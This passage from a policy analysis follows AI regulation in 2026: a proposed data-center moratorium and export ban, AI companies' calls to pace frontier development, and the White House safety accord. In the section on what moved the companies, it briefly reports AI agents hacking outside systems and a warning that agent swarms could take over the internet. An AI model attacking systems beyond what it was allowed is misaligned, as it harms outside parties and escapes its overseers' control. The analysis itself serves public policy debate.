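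The AI data center moratorium bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, as her office announced in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one. Democrats will have more power there, but supporters would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The landslide votes against local data centers make the bill easier to defend, but they don't change the number of votes it needs.

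If it did pass, the danger from frontier models would probably grow more slowly, but it wouldn't stop growing. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 to develop models and 70 to serve customers. With construction frozen, it could still double the computing power for development by moving 30 units from serving customers. If its training methods also became twice as efficient each year, those 60 units would do as much after three years as 480 would today. The ban on upgrades would help, because the company couldn't replace old chips with better ones.

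Companies would also have an incentive to build abroad. The bill would therefore ban the export of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. That would make it much harder for an American company to move its data centers to the Gulf, for example. The ban would work less well against a country that can make its own chips, and it would depend on the Commerce Department's ability to control chips made in Taiwan and catch smugglers. Many allied governments would have to copy a demanding American law or lose access to the hardware, and they would lobby hard for exemptions.

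So whether the moratorium reduced danger would depend more on the export ban than on the construction ban that makes the bill popular. If Congress kept the construction ban and dropped the export ban, much of the building might move abroad. Leicht expects popular campaigns to garble policies in this way. But with both bans, the bill would gain some time, and its approval condition makes it more closely connected to frontier safety than a purely local ban is.

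### The companies ask for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival AI developers backed slower development within nine hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded with support.

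Amodei proposed that American companies keep training models but slow down by no more than their lead over China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by independent board members. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

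The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will therefore hire auditors a year before Illinois requires any, but the White House, unlike Illinois, can't fine a company that doesn't comply. In a statement from his office after the SB 1047 veto, Senator Wiener had already complained that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary promises and that they "rarely work out well for the public".

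OpenAI followed on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits would change over time. Constantin (2026) describes the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* as something for AI labs to agree on among themselves.

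The proposal resembles licensing in that respect, but licensing requires someone with the power to refuse a licence. OpenAI also suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This score may miss dangerous skills that a model learns in later training. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the whole idea as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

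### What moved the companies

Incidents affected what the companies said and signed. In his essay, Amodei said he changed course because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. He warned that a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The accord commits companies to ensuring that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects that wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

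Warnings inside the companies seem to have had less effect. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This casts doubt on whether experts can persuade companies in private, at least before something has visibly gone wrong.

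Outside pressure was also growing. Amodei published the essay less than eight weeks before the midterms, as members of Congress were begging the House Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Sanders was already pushing to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

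David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, suggested that the companies' appeal might be "an election-season psyop" or an attempt to capture the regulators. OpenAI's proposal came almost four weeks after the election, which counts somewhat against the first idea. But Democrats had won, and many had campaigned against Big Tech, so a company that feared a new law had as much reason to look responsible after the election as before it.

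A comparison with China gives a little more evidence. Chinese developers could read about the same incidents but faced no midterms and no Sanders bill, and Berkowitz found no similar change of heart among them. This suggests that the incidents alone weren't enough. But Chinese developers also had other reasons to carry on, since they were behind and the worst reported failures had happened in American companies.

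Private bargaining seems to have determined the form of the result. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A June executive order led to a framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the framework confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Negotiators could agree quickly because so few people were involved, but outsiders couldn't check what the companies had promised. The accord was public, but it also came out of talks between the companies and the White House, and it contained no penalties.

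The most likely explanation is that incidents made the danger credible, public and political pressure made silence risky, and private talks kept the commitments voluntary. Their relative weight is a matter of judgement, because nobody can test what would have happened that autumn without one of them. Companies had been negotiating with officials since at least May, but they promised outside auditors only after a summer of incidents and in the middle of an election campaign. This suggests that advocates can't rely on private talks alone.

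Their support for legislation will be a harder test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but called for a law that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. That goes well beyond the state laws, and such a bill would force the other companies to say whether they want binding limits too. It will matter whether a regulator could stop a training run, and which companies lobby to remove that power.
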